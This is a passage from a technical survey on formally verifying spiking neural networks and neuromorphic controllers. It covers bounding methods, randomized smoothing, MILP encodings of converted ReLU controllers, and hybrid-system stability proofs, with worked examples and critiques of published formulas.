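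Sigma-delta networks often also have a send threshold, η, so that small changes accumulate until they reach η and are sent. The cancellation is then inexact by the amount not yet sent, which shifts the running total by at most η times the sum of the absolute weights, however long the sequence is. Das uses this kind of network for PilotNet, which predicts a car's steering angle from camera images. The thesis derives constraints for the network and a plan for simplifying it before the check, but reports no completed verification.

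Das also gives Z3 upper and lower bounds on each running total, so that it can discard impossible values early. This usually sped up the checks by a factor of 1.0 to 1.7, and by 3.5 at best. The printed formula for the bounds is wrong for negative weights. With one weight of −1, no bias and an input between 0 and 1, it requires the total to be at least 0 and at most −1. No number satisfies this, so the solver would return "unsatisfiable", the same result as for a successful proof, whatever property was being checked.

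The program itself probably uses correct bounds, since the versions with and without them gave the same verdict counts wherever neither timed out. But the same mistake could occur in any encoding. An easy test is to remove the negated property and have the solver search for any run of the network. If none exists, the constraints contradict one another, and the earlier "proof" does not show that the property holds.

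### Bounds instead of a search

Bounding methods avoid searching over whether each neuron spikes or stays silent. They calculate a range for every membrane potential, layer by layer and time step by time step, and accept the property if it holds for every output that the final ranges allow. These methods are sound but incomplete.

In *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), Liang, Xu and colleagues adapted two bounding methods from conventional networks. The simpler one, S-IBP, keeps a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each potential.

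| Potential before the threshold test | Spike | Potential after the test |
|---|---|---|
| u < θ | 0 | between l and u |
| l ≥ θ | 1 | 0 |
| l < θ ≤ u | 0 or 1 | between min(0, l) and θ |

The method loses precision in the last row. Suppose a neuron has threshold 1 and leak factor 0.5. It receives a guaranteed input of 0.6 at every step and an additional 0.5 that may or may not arrive. At step 1 the potential is between 0.6 and 1.1, so the neuron may fire. After the threshold test, the potential is between 0 and 1. Half of it remains at step 2, which makes the new range 0.6 to 1.6. The range stays the same at every later step, so S-IBP can never rule out either a spike or silence, and over 12 steps it allows any number of spikes from 0 to 12. But the guaranteed input alone makes the neuron fire at least once every three steps, so it must fire at least four times.

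S-CROWN, the second method, keeps track of how the spike depends on the potential. When the neuron may or may not fire, it confines the spike s between two straight lines. In the example, the potential v at step 1 is between 0.6 and 1.1, and the lines give

0 ≤ s ≤ (v − 0.6)/0.4

so a potential near 0.6 makes a spike nearly impossible. By combining such lines from the output back to the input, S-CROWN obtains a bound on the output as a linear function of the input spikes. This costs more than S-IBP but usually gives tighter bounds, and neither method needs an exponential search.

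Liang and colleagues applied these bounds to networks with layers of 512, 256 and 10 neurons, and to a convolutional network that ends in layers of 256 and 10. These networks are much larger than any that Z3 has handled here. They normally run for 10 steps, but the bounds worked best with 3, partly because the bounds became too loose over longer runs.

The guarantee is also narrower than local robustness. The user first selects the input positions that may be wrong, and the bounds cover every combination of spikes at those positions. Liang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee robustness when up to a given number of positions may change, wherever they are. This seems somewhat pessimistic. In the first hidden layer, Δ flips can raise a neuron's potential at one step by at most the sum of the Δ largest possible increases, so a bound for this case does exist, though it may be too loose to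 be useful.

They used the bounds mainly to train more robust networks, which they tested with attacks. In the best case, on MNIST, the share of images misclassified under attack fell from 50.7 to 13.0 percent, while errors on unmodified images rose from 0.3 to 4.0 percent. This is good evidence that the training helps, but it does not certify any decision, since a stronger attack might succeed.

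*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the same accumulation of error over time in conventional recurrent networks, which also carry a state from one step to the next. An imprecise bound does more harm at an early step than at a later one because the error carries into every later calculation. In a spiking network, it would probably help to treat the uncertain neurons of the first few steps exactly, checking the cases "fires" and "stays silent" separately, and to use bounds for the rest.

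### Guarantees from random inputs

Randomized smoothing instead runs the network on many randomly altered copies of an input and uses the most common decision. A small change to the input barely changes how likely each copy is, so it cannot change the result if one decision is common enough.

Rate coding often involves randomness of this kind already. Suppose an encoder makes each input spike with a probability equal to the pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. We can encode two images with the same random numbers. If a pixel has brightness x in one image and x′ in the other, its spikes differ at any given step with probability |x − x′|. Over T steps, the chance that the two encodings differ anywhere is at most

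T · Σ|xₙ − x′ₙ|

and the probability of any decision can change by no more than this. If the network chooses y for 90 percent of encodings and T = 10, then y remains the most common decision for every image whose pixels differ by less than 0.04 in total. The argument never looks inside the network, so it holds for a network of any size. But 0.04 is a tiny distance, equal to about ten of the 255 grey levels for the whole image. Randomized smoothing in its usual form adds noise deliberately and relies on sharper mathematics to certify larger distances.

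*RSC-SNN* (2024) argues that rate-coded networks tend to resist attacks because random rate coding is equivalent to randomized smoothing. It proposes a new coding based on smoothing, which increased resistance further in experiments, though accuracy on unmodified images could still be improved. Like the result of Liang and colleagues, this increase was measured and does not come with a certified distance.

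A smoothing guarantee can also be wrong, because the 90 percent is estimated from a finite number of runs. An engineer should use a cautious lower estimate, and even that will occasionally be too high. The guarantee applies to the most common decision over many encodings, but a controller that encodes its measurements once per command acts on a single draw. With the figures above, its decision would differ from y up to 10 percent of the time even on unaltered input. To benefit from the guarantee, the controller would have to run the network many times for each command, which would use up much of the energy that a neuromorphic chip saves.

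## Checking the output range of a controller converted from a conventional network

Most controllers output a quantity, such as a force, rather than a class label, so the natural property to prove is that this quantity stays within a range. Gupta and colleagues check this for spiking controllers converted from conventional ones. Existing tools can calculate the range of the conventional controller's commands, and a MILP solver then checks whether the spiking controller's commands can leave that range.

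### The procedure

The conventional controller consists of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Gupta and colleagues took five such trained controllers from a verification competition's benchmarks and treated each as follows.

1. Calculate the range of the original controller's commands with POLAR-Express, a tool for analyzing conventional neural controllers. This becomes the safe range.
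2. Convert the controller with Nengo, a Python tool for building spiking networks. The conversion replaces each ReLU with a spiking neuron and keeps the weights and biases.
3. Starting from T = 1, increase the number of time steps until the mean squared difference between the two controllers, over 5,000 random inputs, is below a chosen target.
4. Simulate the spiking controller on 500 random inputs. If none of the commands leaves the safe range, ask the solver to prove that none ever can.
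5. If the proof succeeds, use this T. Otherwise, calculate how far the commands do reach, and either accept the wider range or try the next T.

The controller must finish its T steps before the next command is due, which limits T. For the single pendulum, Gupta and colleagues assumed 0.0025 seconds per step, so at most 20 steps fit into a control period, though a faster chip would allow more.

### A ReLU made of spikes

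The replacement is the spiking rectified linear neuron, the neuron described earlier with integer-sized spikes and reset by subtraction, but without a leak. With a constant input of 4.6 and a threshold of 1, it emits spikes of size 4 and 5 that average close to 4.6.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two inputs, two hidden neurons and an output that adds up the hidden neurons' spikes. The first hidden neuron has weights 0.6 and 0.8, and the second has −0.1 and 0.5. If the inputs are 5 and 2 at every step, the hidden neurons receive 4.6 and 0.5, so the original ReLU network outputs 5.1.

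| Step | Neuron 1: potential | Spike | Left over | Neuron 2: potential | Spike | Left over | Output | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.67 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

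The command is the running average at step T. To find its error, let s be a hidden neuron's constant input, a(t) its spike size and p(t) the potential left over after step t. Each step adds s and removes a(t), so p(t) = p(t−1) + s − a(t). Adding this up over T steps, starting from p(0) = 0, gives

(a(1) + … + a(T))/T = s − p(T)/T

The leftover potential is at least 0 and less than 1, so each hidden neuron's average is too low by less than 1/T. The output adds two such averages, so it is too low by less than 2/T. At T = 3, for example, the leftovers are 0.8 and 0.5, and the output is too low by 1.3/3, or about 0.43.

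Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Error Amplification Limits ANN-to-SNN Conversion in Continuous Control*, derive the same relation for all-or-nothing neurons and include the starting potential, so the average is off by (p(0) − p(T))/T. They start each neuron at half its threshold, which limits its error to at most 1/(2T) in either direction.

For a controller with one hidden layer and all potentials starting at zero, the formula bounds the command's error for every input without a solver. The command is too low by at most the sum of the positive output weights divided by T, and too high by at most the sum of the absolute values of the negative output weights divided by T.

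In a second hidden layer, a neuron's input is no longer constant because it arrives as whole-number spikes. The neuron's average output is still within (1 + W)/T of the ReLU value, where W is the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights from the first layer. With 25 incoming weights, this bound can be too wide to be useful when T is small.

The second-layer bound also assumes that a neuron's potential can go negative. This is true in the constraints of Gupta and colleagues, but Nengo's published source code discards negative input instead of adding it to the potential. Suppose a first-layer neuron fires at every second step and feeds a second neuron with weight 3 and a bias of −1. The second neuron's input alternates between −1 and 2, so its average output should be 0.5. Under the constraints, its potential goes to −1 and then to 1, so it emits a spike of size 1 every two steps,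 which gives the correct average. Nengo's neuron discards the −1 and emits a spike of size 2 every two steps, so its average is 1, however large T is.

Gupta and colleagues do not state which version of Nengo they used, so it is unclear whether this affected their controllers. It makes no difference in a network with a single hidden layer, where each neuron's input is constant. With more layers, an engineer who deploys Nengo's neuron should rewrite the constraints to match it.

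The code also multiplies the input by the length of a time step. With a step length of 0.001, the neuron with input 4.6 would first fire at step 218. The constraints therefore correspond to a step length of 1.

### The constraints

The variables for each neuron at step t are its weighted input s, its potential z before firing, its rectified potential r, its spike size a and its leftover potential p. All potentials are in multiples of the threshold.

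| Part | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Starting state | p(0) = 0 |
| Potential | z(t) = λp(t−1) + s(t), with λ = 1 for no leak |
| ReLU | r ≥ z, r ≥ 0, r ≤ z + Mq and r ≤ M(1 − q), with q equal to 0 or 1 |
| Floor | a ≤ r and a + 1 ≥ r + ε, with a a whole number |
| Carry-over | p(t) = z(t) − a(t) |
| Command | the output neuron's weighted input, averaged over T steps |
| Negated property | command ≥ u in one query, command ≤ l in another |

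A linear constraint cannot contain an "if", so encoding the ReLU requires the switch q and a large constant M. When q = 0, the constraints force r to equal z, which is possible only if z is not negative. When q = 1, they force r to be zero, which is possible only if z is not positive. In each case, M is large enough that the other upper limit on r has no effect.

The floor constraints set a to the largest whole number that does not exceed r. The tiny positive number ε ensures that a equals r when r is itself a whole number. For neuron 1 at step 1, z and r are both 4.6, so a must be 4 and the carry-over is 0.6.

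If neither query has a solution, the controller's output never leaves the range from l to u. If the controller has several outputs, additional switches allow a single query to check whether any output can exceed its upper limit.

The printed list also omits the permitted range of each input and the requirement that the input stay the same for all T steps, so anyone rebuilding the encoding has to add both. If the input could change between steps, a proof would still be valid, but the solver might return counterexamples that cannot occur. The list has no bias term either, but an extra input fixed at 1 can supply it.

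### What "proven" means with a numerical solver

Gupta and colleagues give M as plus infinity and ε as minus infinity, but a numerical solver cannot use these values. Infinity times q is undefined when q = 0. With ε at minus infinity, the second floor constraint would always hold, so a neuron could emit a smaller spike than it should, or none. Their program presumably used finite numbers, and the meaning of the result depends on which ones.

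M must be at least as large as the largest absolute value any potential can reach. In the example network, inputs of 5 and 0 give neuron 2 an input of −0.5 at every step, so its potential falls to −3 after six steps. With M = 2, the model would exclude this run, and the solver could report as proved a property that the run violates. Because a potential can keep falling, the required M increases with T.

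A very large M causes a different problem because solvers accept a value as whole if it is close enough to an integer. Suppose M is 1,000,000 and the solver accepts q = 0.00001 as zero. Then r can exceed z by 10, and the neuron can emit a spike of size 10 when it should emit none. Simulating the resulting counterexample would expose the error. But very large constants also worsen the solver's rounding errors, and if these lead it to wrongly report "no solution", there is no counterexample to simulate. It is therefore better to use the input ranges to calculate a separate M for each neuron at each step.

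A positive ε excludes potentials just below a whole number, so an unsafe controller would pass the check if its only unsafe commands came from those potentials. Setting ε to 0 is safer, because it allows either spike size when the potential is exactly a whole number. This can produce false counterexamples but not false proofs.

The device also rounds, which can change the output. At step 5 in the example, the potential of neuron 1 is exactly 5. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic stores 4.6 as a slightly smaller number, so the computed potential is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ below 5 and the neuron emits a spike of size 4. The average over five steps is then 4.8 instead of 5.

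A small margin should go into the floor constraints, as a ≤ r + δ and a + 1 ≥ r − δ, so that the neuron can round either way when its potential is within δ of a whole number. A small margin between the commands and the safe limits would not help much here, because a minute error in the potential moved the command by 0.2. If δ is larger than the rounding error that the device can accumulate, the proof also covers the device's arithmetic. The margin in the constraints also makes the solver's own small violations less likely to affect the result.

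Teuber (2025) also points out in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that errors from finite precision can build up into unsafe decisions in neural controllers generally, and that efficient hardware often uses even coarser arithmetic. Research on verifying such low-precision networks typically checks how outputs relate to inputs but leaves out the closed loop.

"Proven" here means that a floating-point search found no violation, within its tolerances. This is much stronger evidence than random tests, but weaker than a proof checked in a proof assistant. For a small controller, an engineer could rerun the final query in a solver that uses exact fractions, such as Z3.

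### Five controllers

Only two of the five controllers passed. In the table, the two cruise controllers regulate a car's distance from the one ahead.

| Controller | Hidden neurons | Safe range | T checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear inverted pendulum | 10 | −15.51 to 15.34 | 10 | proven in 0.07 s |
| Double pendulum (two outputs) | 25 + 25 | −5.87 to −3.69 and −6.36 to −3.42 | 6 | proven in 3.7 s |
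| Single pendulum | 25 + 25 | −0.781 to −0.543 | 4 to 20 | failed every time |
| Cruise controller, 3 hidden layers | 60 | −1.460 to −0.732 | 3 to 5 | failed every time |
| Cruise controller, 5 hidden layers | 100 | −8.820 to −6.850 | 3 to 5 | failed every time |

The 500 random simulations exposed all of the failures, so the solver was mainly used to calculate how large the three controllers' commands could get. It often ran out of time when asked directly for the largest possible command, so Gupta and colleagues used a binary search over candidate limits. They raised the limit in steps of 0.01 until the solver proved that no command could exceed it, then refined the limit to within 0.001.

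If the solver times out during the narrowing, the search keeps the last proven limit, which is valid but may be loose. However, the printed version of the search stops raising the limit after five attempts and continues even if all five proofs failed, so it can report a limit that the solver never proved.

For the single pendulum, only the upper limit of −0.543 was ever violated.

| T | Mean squared error | Highest command | Above the limit by | Time |
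|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0414 | −0.295 | 0.248 | 0.19 s |
| 7 | 0.0069 | −0.485 | 0.058 | 1.7 s |
| 10 | 0.0070 | −0.501 | 0.042 | 68 s |
| 15 | 0.0034 | −0.439 | 0.104 | 320 s |
| 19 | 0.0010 | −0.529 | 0.014 | 5,674 s |
| 20 | 0.0010 | −0.510 | 0.032 | 9,963 s |

Between T = 7 and T = 15 the mean squared error halved, but the worst violation nearly doubled. The pattern is even clearer in the larger cruise controller, where the mean squared error fell from 0.00070 to 0.00024 between T = 3 and T = 5, while the highest command rose from 0.031 to 0.063 above the limit.

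The accuracy targets were also uneven. Gupta and colleagues say they chose them within 1 percent of the safe range. But the single pendulum's target, a squared error of 0.05, corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 in a range only 0.24 wide. For the inverted pendulum, the typical error at the target is 0.39 in a range almost 31 wide.

Adding time steps does not reliably reduce the error, because the leftover potential depends on both T and the input. In the example network, the error rises from 0.1 at T = 2 to 0.43 at T = 3, even though the error bound of 2/T shrinks. A controller that passes verification at one T may therefore fail at a larger one. If an engineer raises the double pendulum controller's T from 6 to 8 for better accuracy, it needs a new proof.

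A neuron that starts at zero always loses its leftover potential, which will often make the command too weak. This may explain the direction of the failures. A command that is too weak lies above the upper limit of the single pendulum's range, but it usually stays inside the inverted pendulum's range, which includes zero. Starting each neuron at half its threshold, as Xu and colleagues do, might help the single pendulum, though nobody seems to have tested this on these benchmarks.

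Failing the check means only that the spiking controller can issue a command outside the range calculated for the original. A plant may well tolerate such a command, so a failure does not mean that the pendulum would fall. POLAR-Express overestimates the range, so a controller can also pass even if it issues commands slightly more extreme than any the original would issue.

### From one command to many

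The proofs establish safe ranges for only a single round of control from the benchmark's initial conditions. For the inverted pendulum, two of the four inputs can vary and the other two, presumably the speeds, are fixed at zero. After the first command the pendulum is moving, so the next measurement is outside the set of inputs that the proof covers. To cover a whole run, an engineer would need a set of states that the plant never leaves, but the constraints do not include the plant.

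A stronger property would limit the difference between the two controllers. Gupta and colleagues mention proving the converted controller equivalent to the original as an alternative. An engineer could encode both networks in one MILP and show that their commands never differ by more than some amount d. This would rule out a controller whose commands stay in range but act in the wrong direction. The engineer could also treat the conversion error as a bounded disturbance and use control theory to analyze its effect with the plant included.

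Xu and colleagues use simulated robots to show why the feedback loop matters. They converted a conventional controller for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, with T = 8. Using the spiking controller's commands in the states that the original visits reduced the reward by less than 0.5 percent. When the spiking controller ran the robot itself, the reward fell substantially, because small errors in successive commands tended to be in the same direction and led the robot into states that the original avoids. Across four robots trained with the same method, converted controllers with all-or-nothing neurons kept on average 65 percent of the original reward at T = 8 and 90 percent at T = 32.

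Their remedy is to carry part of the leftover potential into the next decision. With T = 1 and a fresh start each time, the example network issues the command 4 at every decision, when it should issue 5.1. If it keeps its leftover potential, it issues 4, 6, 4, 6, 5 and 5, which averages 5. With this change, the robots kept 72 percent of the reward at T = 8 and 94 percent at T = 32. These percentages are measured averages and do not bound the worst case.

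With this change, the constraint p(0) = 0 no longer holds for every decision. The engineer can replace it with 0 ≤ p(0) ≤ 1, so that the proof covers every possible history. But each neuron's error can then be up to 1/T in either direction, so the controller is less likely to pass. The check also cannot account for errors that cancel over several decisions, because it covers one decision at a time.

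No closed-loop version of this check seems to have appeared by October 2026. Das's follow-up thesis on sigma-delta networks does not include a plant. According to Gupta and colleagues, the earlier timed-automata study by Pradhan and colleagues modeled both the plant and the controller but could not handle large networks. Existing closed-loop proofs instead treat the spikes as jumps in a hybrid system.

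## Modelling a spiking controller and its plant as one hybrid system

A hybrid model describes the plant and the neurons with one set of equations, so a proof can cover the loop from each command, through the plant, to the next measurement. This is difficult because every spike interrupts the continuous evolution that the equations describe.

### Flow and jump

Between spikes the model flows, meaning the plant's state and the membrane potentials change continuously according to differential equations. When a potential reaches its threshold, the model jumps, which instantly changes the plant's state and resets the neuron.

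In *Analysis of a Simple Neuromorphic Controller for Linear Systems*, Petri, Scheres and colleagues (2024) write down this model for the two-neuron controller described in the first section. For a plant with one state x and a target of zero, the flow is

x′ = ax, p₁′ = −μp₁ + max(0, x), p₂′ = −μp₂ + max(0, −x)

where a is the rate at which the plant runs away from the target, p₁ and p₂ are the potentials, and μ is the leak rate (zero for no leak). There are two possible jumps, with θ the threshold and c the size of the kick.

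| Condition | Plant | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ ≥ θ | x := x − c | p₁ := 0 |
| p₂ ≥ θ | x := x + c | p₂ := 0 |

At the instant of a spike, x has two values, one before the kick and one after. The state in the theorems is therefore x(t, j), where j is the number of spikes so far.

In 1990, DeWeerth, Nielsen and colleagues controlled an electric motor with pulses from a neuron-like circuit. According to Petri and colleagues, the circuit worked even at low speeds, where friction made a conventional analog controller fail, but nobody had formally analyzed its guarantees. In *A Framework for Modeling and Analysis of Robust Stability for Spiking Neurons* (2014), Phillips and Sanfelice applied hybrid-systems methods to the neurons themselves.

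### A loop worked by hand

Suppose a = 1, the neurons do not leak, the threshold is 0.2 and the kick is 0.4. The plant starts at x = 0.5 with both potentials at zero. While x is positive, x and p₁ both rise at the rate x, so when p₁ has risen by 0.2, x has too.

| Spike | Time | x before the kick | x after the kick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
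| 4 | 3.04 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

After the fourth spike, x is back at 0.1, its value after the second, so the last two rows repeat forever. The state never settles at zero but stays within 0.3 of it, which is practical stability as defined earlier.

The radius of 0.3 applies only to this starting state. Starting from 0.45, the plant eventually swings out to 0.35, and other starting states produce swings arbitrarily close to 0.4. Starting from exactly 0.4, it reaches zero after two spikes and stays there, because at zero the state does not grow and no neuron charges, but any disturbance would set it moving again. A guarantee for every starting state therefore needs a radius of 0.4.

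Each of the early spikes brings x closer to zero by 0.2, which is the kick of 0.4 minus the growth of 0.2 between spikes. With a kick of 0.2, x would return to 0.5 after every spike. With a kick of 0.1, it would move away from zero by 0.1 per spike. The kick must therefore exceed the growth, which for a neuron without a leak is aθ. If the engineer has underestimated a and it is really 2, the growth is 0.4, which cancels the controller's kick.

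Halving both the threshold and the kick halves the final radius. But each spike then gains only 0.1, so the controller needs about twice as many spikes to recover from the same disturbance.

### The theorem for two neurons

A leak delays the spike, which gives the plant more time to grow. If a neuron starts from zero and fires after a time τ, its equation gives

|x|(e^(aτ) − e^(−μτ))/(a + μ) = θ

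where x is the state at the start of the interval. Since e^(−μτ) is at most 1, the growth |x|(e^(aτ) − 1) is at most (a + μ)θ.

Petri and colleagues require this growth to be at most a share ρ of the kick, with ρ between 0 and 1:

(a + μ)θ ≤ ρc

They then define a starting region with radius

R = c(1 + ρ)/((1 + ρ)² − 1)

If both potentials start at zero and the plant starts within σR of the target, for a suitable σ below 1, the theorem guarantees

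|x(t, j)| ≤ κʲ|x(0)| + 2c

for a factor κ below 1. It also guarantees at least θ/(R + 2c) units of time between spikes.

In the worked loop, ρ is 0.5 and R is 0.48, so the start at 0.5 is just outside the region. The final bound 2c is 0.8, twice the true radius. The guaranteed gap between spikes is 0.16, while the shortest gap in the table is 0.34. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 extends the region to 0.89 but reduces the guaranteed gap to 0.06, so a larger region requires faster neurons and a faster actuator.

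The minimum gap matters for the proof as well as the hardware, because without it a model can have infinitely many jumps in a finite interval, like an ideal ball whose bounces get shorter and shorter. A bound that holds after every jump would then not cover any time after that interval.

The proof depends on the plant having only one state variable. Such a plant cannot cross zero between spikes, so only one neuron charges at a time and both potentials are at zero after every spike. The next spike time therefore depends only on x, which is the only value the proof has to track. A pendulum's output can cross zero between spikes, so both neurons can hold a charge, and the same x can lead to different spike times.

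The printed rate of convergence is too optimistic. The paper gives

κ² = 1 − (1 − σ)(1 + ρ)²

With a = 1, no leak, a kick of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.004, the region's radius is about 20, so a start at 10 is allowed. The formula gives κ ≈ 0.70, which would put x below 7.8 after one spike. But a kick of 0.4 can only bring it to 9.6. One step of the proof drops a factor of σ from a denominator, and restoring it gives

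κ² = 1 − ((1 + ρ)² − 1)(1 − σ)/σ

Here κ is about 0.99. The region, the final bound and the minimum gap are unaffected, but the printed formula gives a recovery time that is far too short.

The paper's simulation also starts outside the region its theorem covers. With a = 1, μ = 0.5, θ = 0.1 and c = 0.5, ρ must be at least 0.3, so R is at most 0.94, but the plant starts at 20. It still settles within 0.375 of zero, inside the guaranteed bound of 1, because the limit on growth holds at any distance. Each spike therefore brings x closer by at least (1 − ρ)c until it is within one kick of zero. But the neurons have to fire much faster far from the target. The shortest gap between spikes in the simulation was 0.005, a tenth of the minimum the theorem guarantees inside the region, and a device that could not fire that quickly might lose control of the plant.

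Petri and colleagues also simulated the loop with measurement noise, disturbances and two unequal neurons. It stayed close to zero, but the theorem doesn't cover any of these cases.

### Keeping a pendulum swinging

Some controllers must keep a plant moving, as with the legs of a walking robot. The property to prove is then that the motion settles into a limit cycle, a repeating motion that nearby trajectories approach. *Rhythmic neuromorphic control of a pendulum* (Petri, Postoyan and Heemels, 2025) proves this for a damped pendulum that receives a kick in its direction of motion each time it passes its lowest point.

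For small angles q and speed v, a pendulum with damping 0.5 follows

q′ = v, v′ = −q − 0.5v

and each kick adds 0.1 to the size of v. Every half-swing lasts 3.24 units of time and leaves 44.4 percent of the speed. If the pendulum arrives at the lowest point with speed v, it therefore arrives the next time with speed

0.444(v + 0.1)

Only the arrival speed v = 0.08 repeats at every half-swing, so there is exactly one limit cycle. On this cycle, the pendulum arrives at speed 0.08, leaves at 0.18 and swings out to about 7 degrees on each side. Any deviation from this arrival speed shrinks to 44.4 percent of its previous size at each half-swing. If the pendulum first arrives at speed 2, its next arrivals are at 0.93, 0.46 and 0.25.

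Petri and colleagues prove that the cycle exists, that it is unique and that other runs converge to it exponentially, for any kick size and any damping between 0 and 2 in these units. They exclude one starting state, a pendulum hanging motionless, because in the model it can stay there forever without a kick.

The stability proof compares a run with another that is already on the cycle and passes the lowest point at the same moments. Both receive the same kicks, which cancel when we subtract one run from the other. The difference therefore behaves like a pendulum without kicks and decays.

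This works because the small-angle equations give every half-swing the same duration. A real pendulum takes longer over wide swings, so the two runs would receive their kicks at different times. In simulations with the exact equations, runs from three starting states all reached the same cycle, including one that started 60 degrees out and moving fast. The theory also shows that sufficiently small disturbances near the cycle cause only small deviations, but it doesn't specify how small the disturbances must be.

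The model contains no membrane potential. Its jump condition is met when the pendulum passes its lowest point, and the kick comes at exactly that moment. The proof therefore covers a kicked pendulum, but an engineer still has to show that the spiking circuit detects the crossing and responds in time.

The instantaneous kick is also a simplification. In *Formalizing Neuromorphic Control Systems*, Medvedeva, Franci and Castaños (2025) use bursts of spikes that push the pendulum for some time, because actuators mostly filter out isolated spikes. Their analysis includes the length of the burst but approximates the swing by a pure sine wave and assumes that the resulting cycle is stable. Neither paper therefore proves stability for bursts of realistic length.

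Both papers also describe controllers that adjust the size of the swing. Petri and colleagues' controller changes the kick by a fixed amount at every turning point, depending on whether the swing was too wide or too narrow. They simulated it with steps of 0.02 and a target of 30 degrees, but have not proven that it works.

### Letting a tool compute the reachable states

Proving these theorems required a separate argument for each plant. A reachability tool, which computes the region of reachable states described earlier, needs only the equations and a set of starting states.

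Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, found a way to use such tools on loops with conventional neural controllers. Their networks consist of sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the input s grows. This output is also the solution of a differential equation. If g starts at 0.5 and follows

g′ = s·g(1 − g)

for one unit of artificial time, it ends at exactly the sigmoid's output for s. The tool can therefore evaluate a layer by letting its units flow for one time unit while the plant stands still. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes a hybrid system with L + 1 modes (sets of flow equations) and 2N continuous variables, and existing tools can analyze it together with the plant.

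Ivanov and colleagues used this to verify that one controller gets an underpowered car up a hill and that another flies a quadrotor to its goal without hitting obstacles. Run time grew linearly with the number of layers. A MILP encoding of the network alone was faster for small networks, but its run time grew exponentially with the number of layers.

*Vancomycert* (2026), a study of a certified drug-delivery controller, says that such checks, including those by Verisig's successor, can cover only a limited time because approximation errors compound from step to step. The stability theorems above have no time limit.

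### When part of a set has fired

A sigmoid unit responds smoothly, so similar inputs give similar outputs, and a verification tool can keep them in one set. Near its threshold, however, a spiking neuron can fire from one state but not from another that is nearly identical.

Suppose the loop in the worked example starts with x anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and both potentials at zero. Depending on the starting value, the first spike occurs between times 0.29 and 0.41. At time 0.35, x is between 0.28 and 0.43 in the runs that have spiked and between 0.57 and 0.68 in the others, so a verification tool has to track two separate sets of states.

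The tool could join them into one box from 0.28 to 0.68, with p₁ anywhere between 0 and 0.2. This is sound, but the box includes states that no run reaches, such as x = 0.68 with a potential of zero. From there x would grow to 0.88 before the next kick, although no real run exceeds 0.8. If the unsafe region began at 0.85, the tool could not prove the loop safe, even though it is.

Keeping the sets separate avoids the loss of precision but can take a lot of computation. If each set straddles one neuron's threshold at every time step and the tool never joins sets, the number of sets can double at each step and reach about a million after 20 steps. For a controller that runs 100 times a second, 20 steps cover only a fifth of a second of flight. If a set straddles the thresholds of ten neurons in the same step, that step alone can split it into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets.

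The loop in the worked example splits more slowly because its sets differ mainly in how many spikes have occurred. But after two spikes, the runs that started with x between 0.4 and 0.6 have x between 0 and 0.2. The next spike comes after 0.69 time units if x is 0.2, and that wait grows without limit as x approaches zero. Some runs can therefore fire many times while others wait for their next spike, and their sets do not merge again.

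The same choice arises in tools for other branching systems. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), which covers conventional networks, limits the number of sets carried from one control step to the next. A tool for spiking controllers could do the same by joining the sets that are closest together, to add as few unreachable states as possible.

### What the tools have managed

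As of October 2026, no one seems to have published results from running a reachability tool on a spiking controller together with its plant. Scheres and colleagues note that few results of any kind give formal closed-loop guarantees for spiking controllers.

The nearest result concerns a single neuron with constant input and no plant. RWTH Aachen's test problem *Spiking neuron model II* describes a neuron much like Izhikevich's. Flow\*, one of the tools that Verisig can use, computed a region containing every state this neuron can reach over 200 units of time, including resets. The starting set was small, with both of the neuron's variables confined to intervals of width 1.

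*How to Learn a Model Checker* (2017) uses a similar neuron, with the safety property that its potential never drops below its resting range. It trains a conventional neural network on up to 20,000 sampled states to predict whether the property would fail. The predictions are fast but can be wrong, so they do not verify the neuron.

Size alone does not explain the gap. RWTH Aachen's *Benchmarks of continuous and hybrid systems* lists the spiking neuron with two variables, one mode and one possible jump. It also lists a controlled two-tank system with 22 variables, 34 modes and 296 jumps. The worked loop needs only three variables and two jumps, so it would be a sensible first test. A network of 100 neurons would probably be much harder, mainly because of the branching.

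An invariant, a set that no run can leave, avoids both the branching and the time limit. In the worked loop, let p be the potential of the neuron that is charging, and let

w = |x| − p

Between spikes, |x| and p grow at the same rate, so w stays constant. At a spike, |x| is w + 0.2. The kick changes |x| to |w − 0.2| and p resets to zero, so the new w is |w − 0.2|. If w is between 0 and 0.2, it stays in that range after every spike, and |x| never exceeds 0.4 because p never exceeds 0.2. From x = 0.5, w starts at 0.5, drops to 0.3 at the first spike and to 0.1 at the second, so the loop enters this set at the second spike and stays there.

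With a leak, w = |x| − (a + μ)p serves the same purpose, because it shrinks towards zero between spikes. For the leaky loop that Petri and colleagues simulated, this gives a final radius of 0.5, half the radius in their theorem.

An SMT solver could check such an invariant in a single query, however many spikes the run contains, but finding one is harder. According to *Vancomycert*, tools such as FOSSIL already prove learned controllers safe using barrier certificates, which are functions that prove that no run crosses a given boundary. For a spiking controller, the function would have to depend on the potentials as well as the plant's state, and the barrier conditions would have to hold across every jump. For general linear plants, Petri and colleagues instead compare the spiking loop with a conventional one already known to be stable.

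## Stability guarantees for larger spiking controllers and plants

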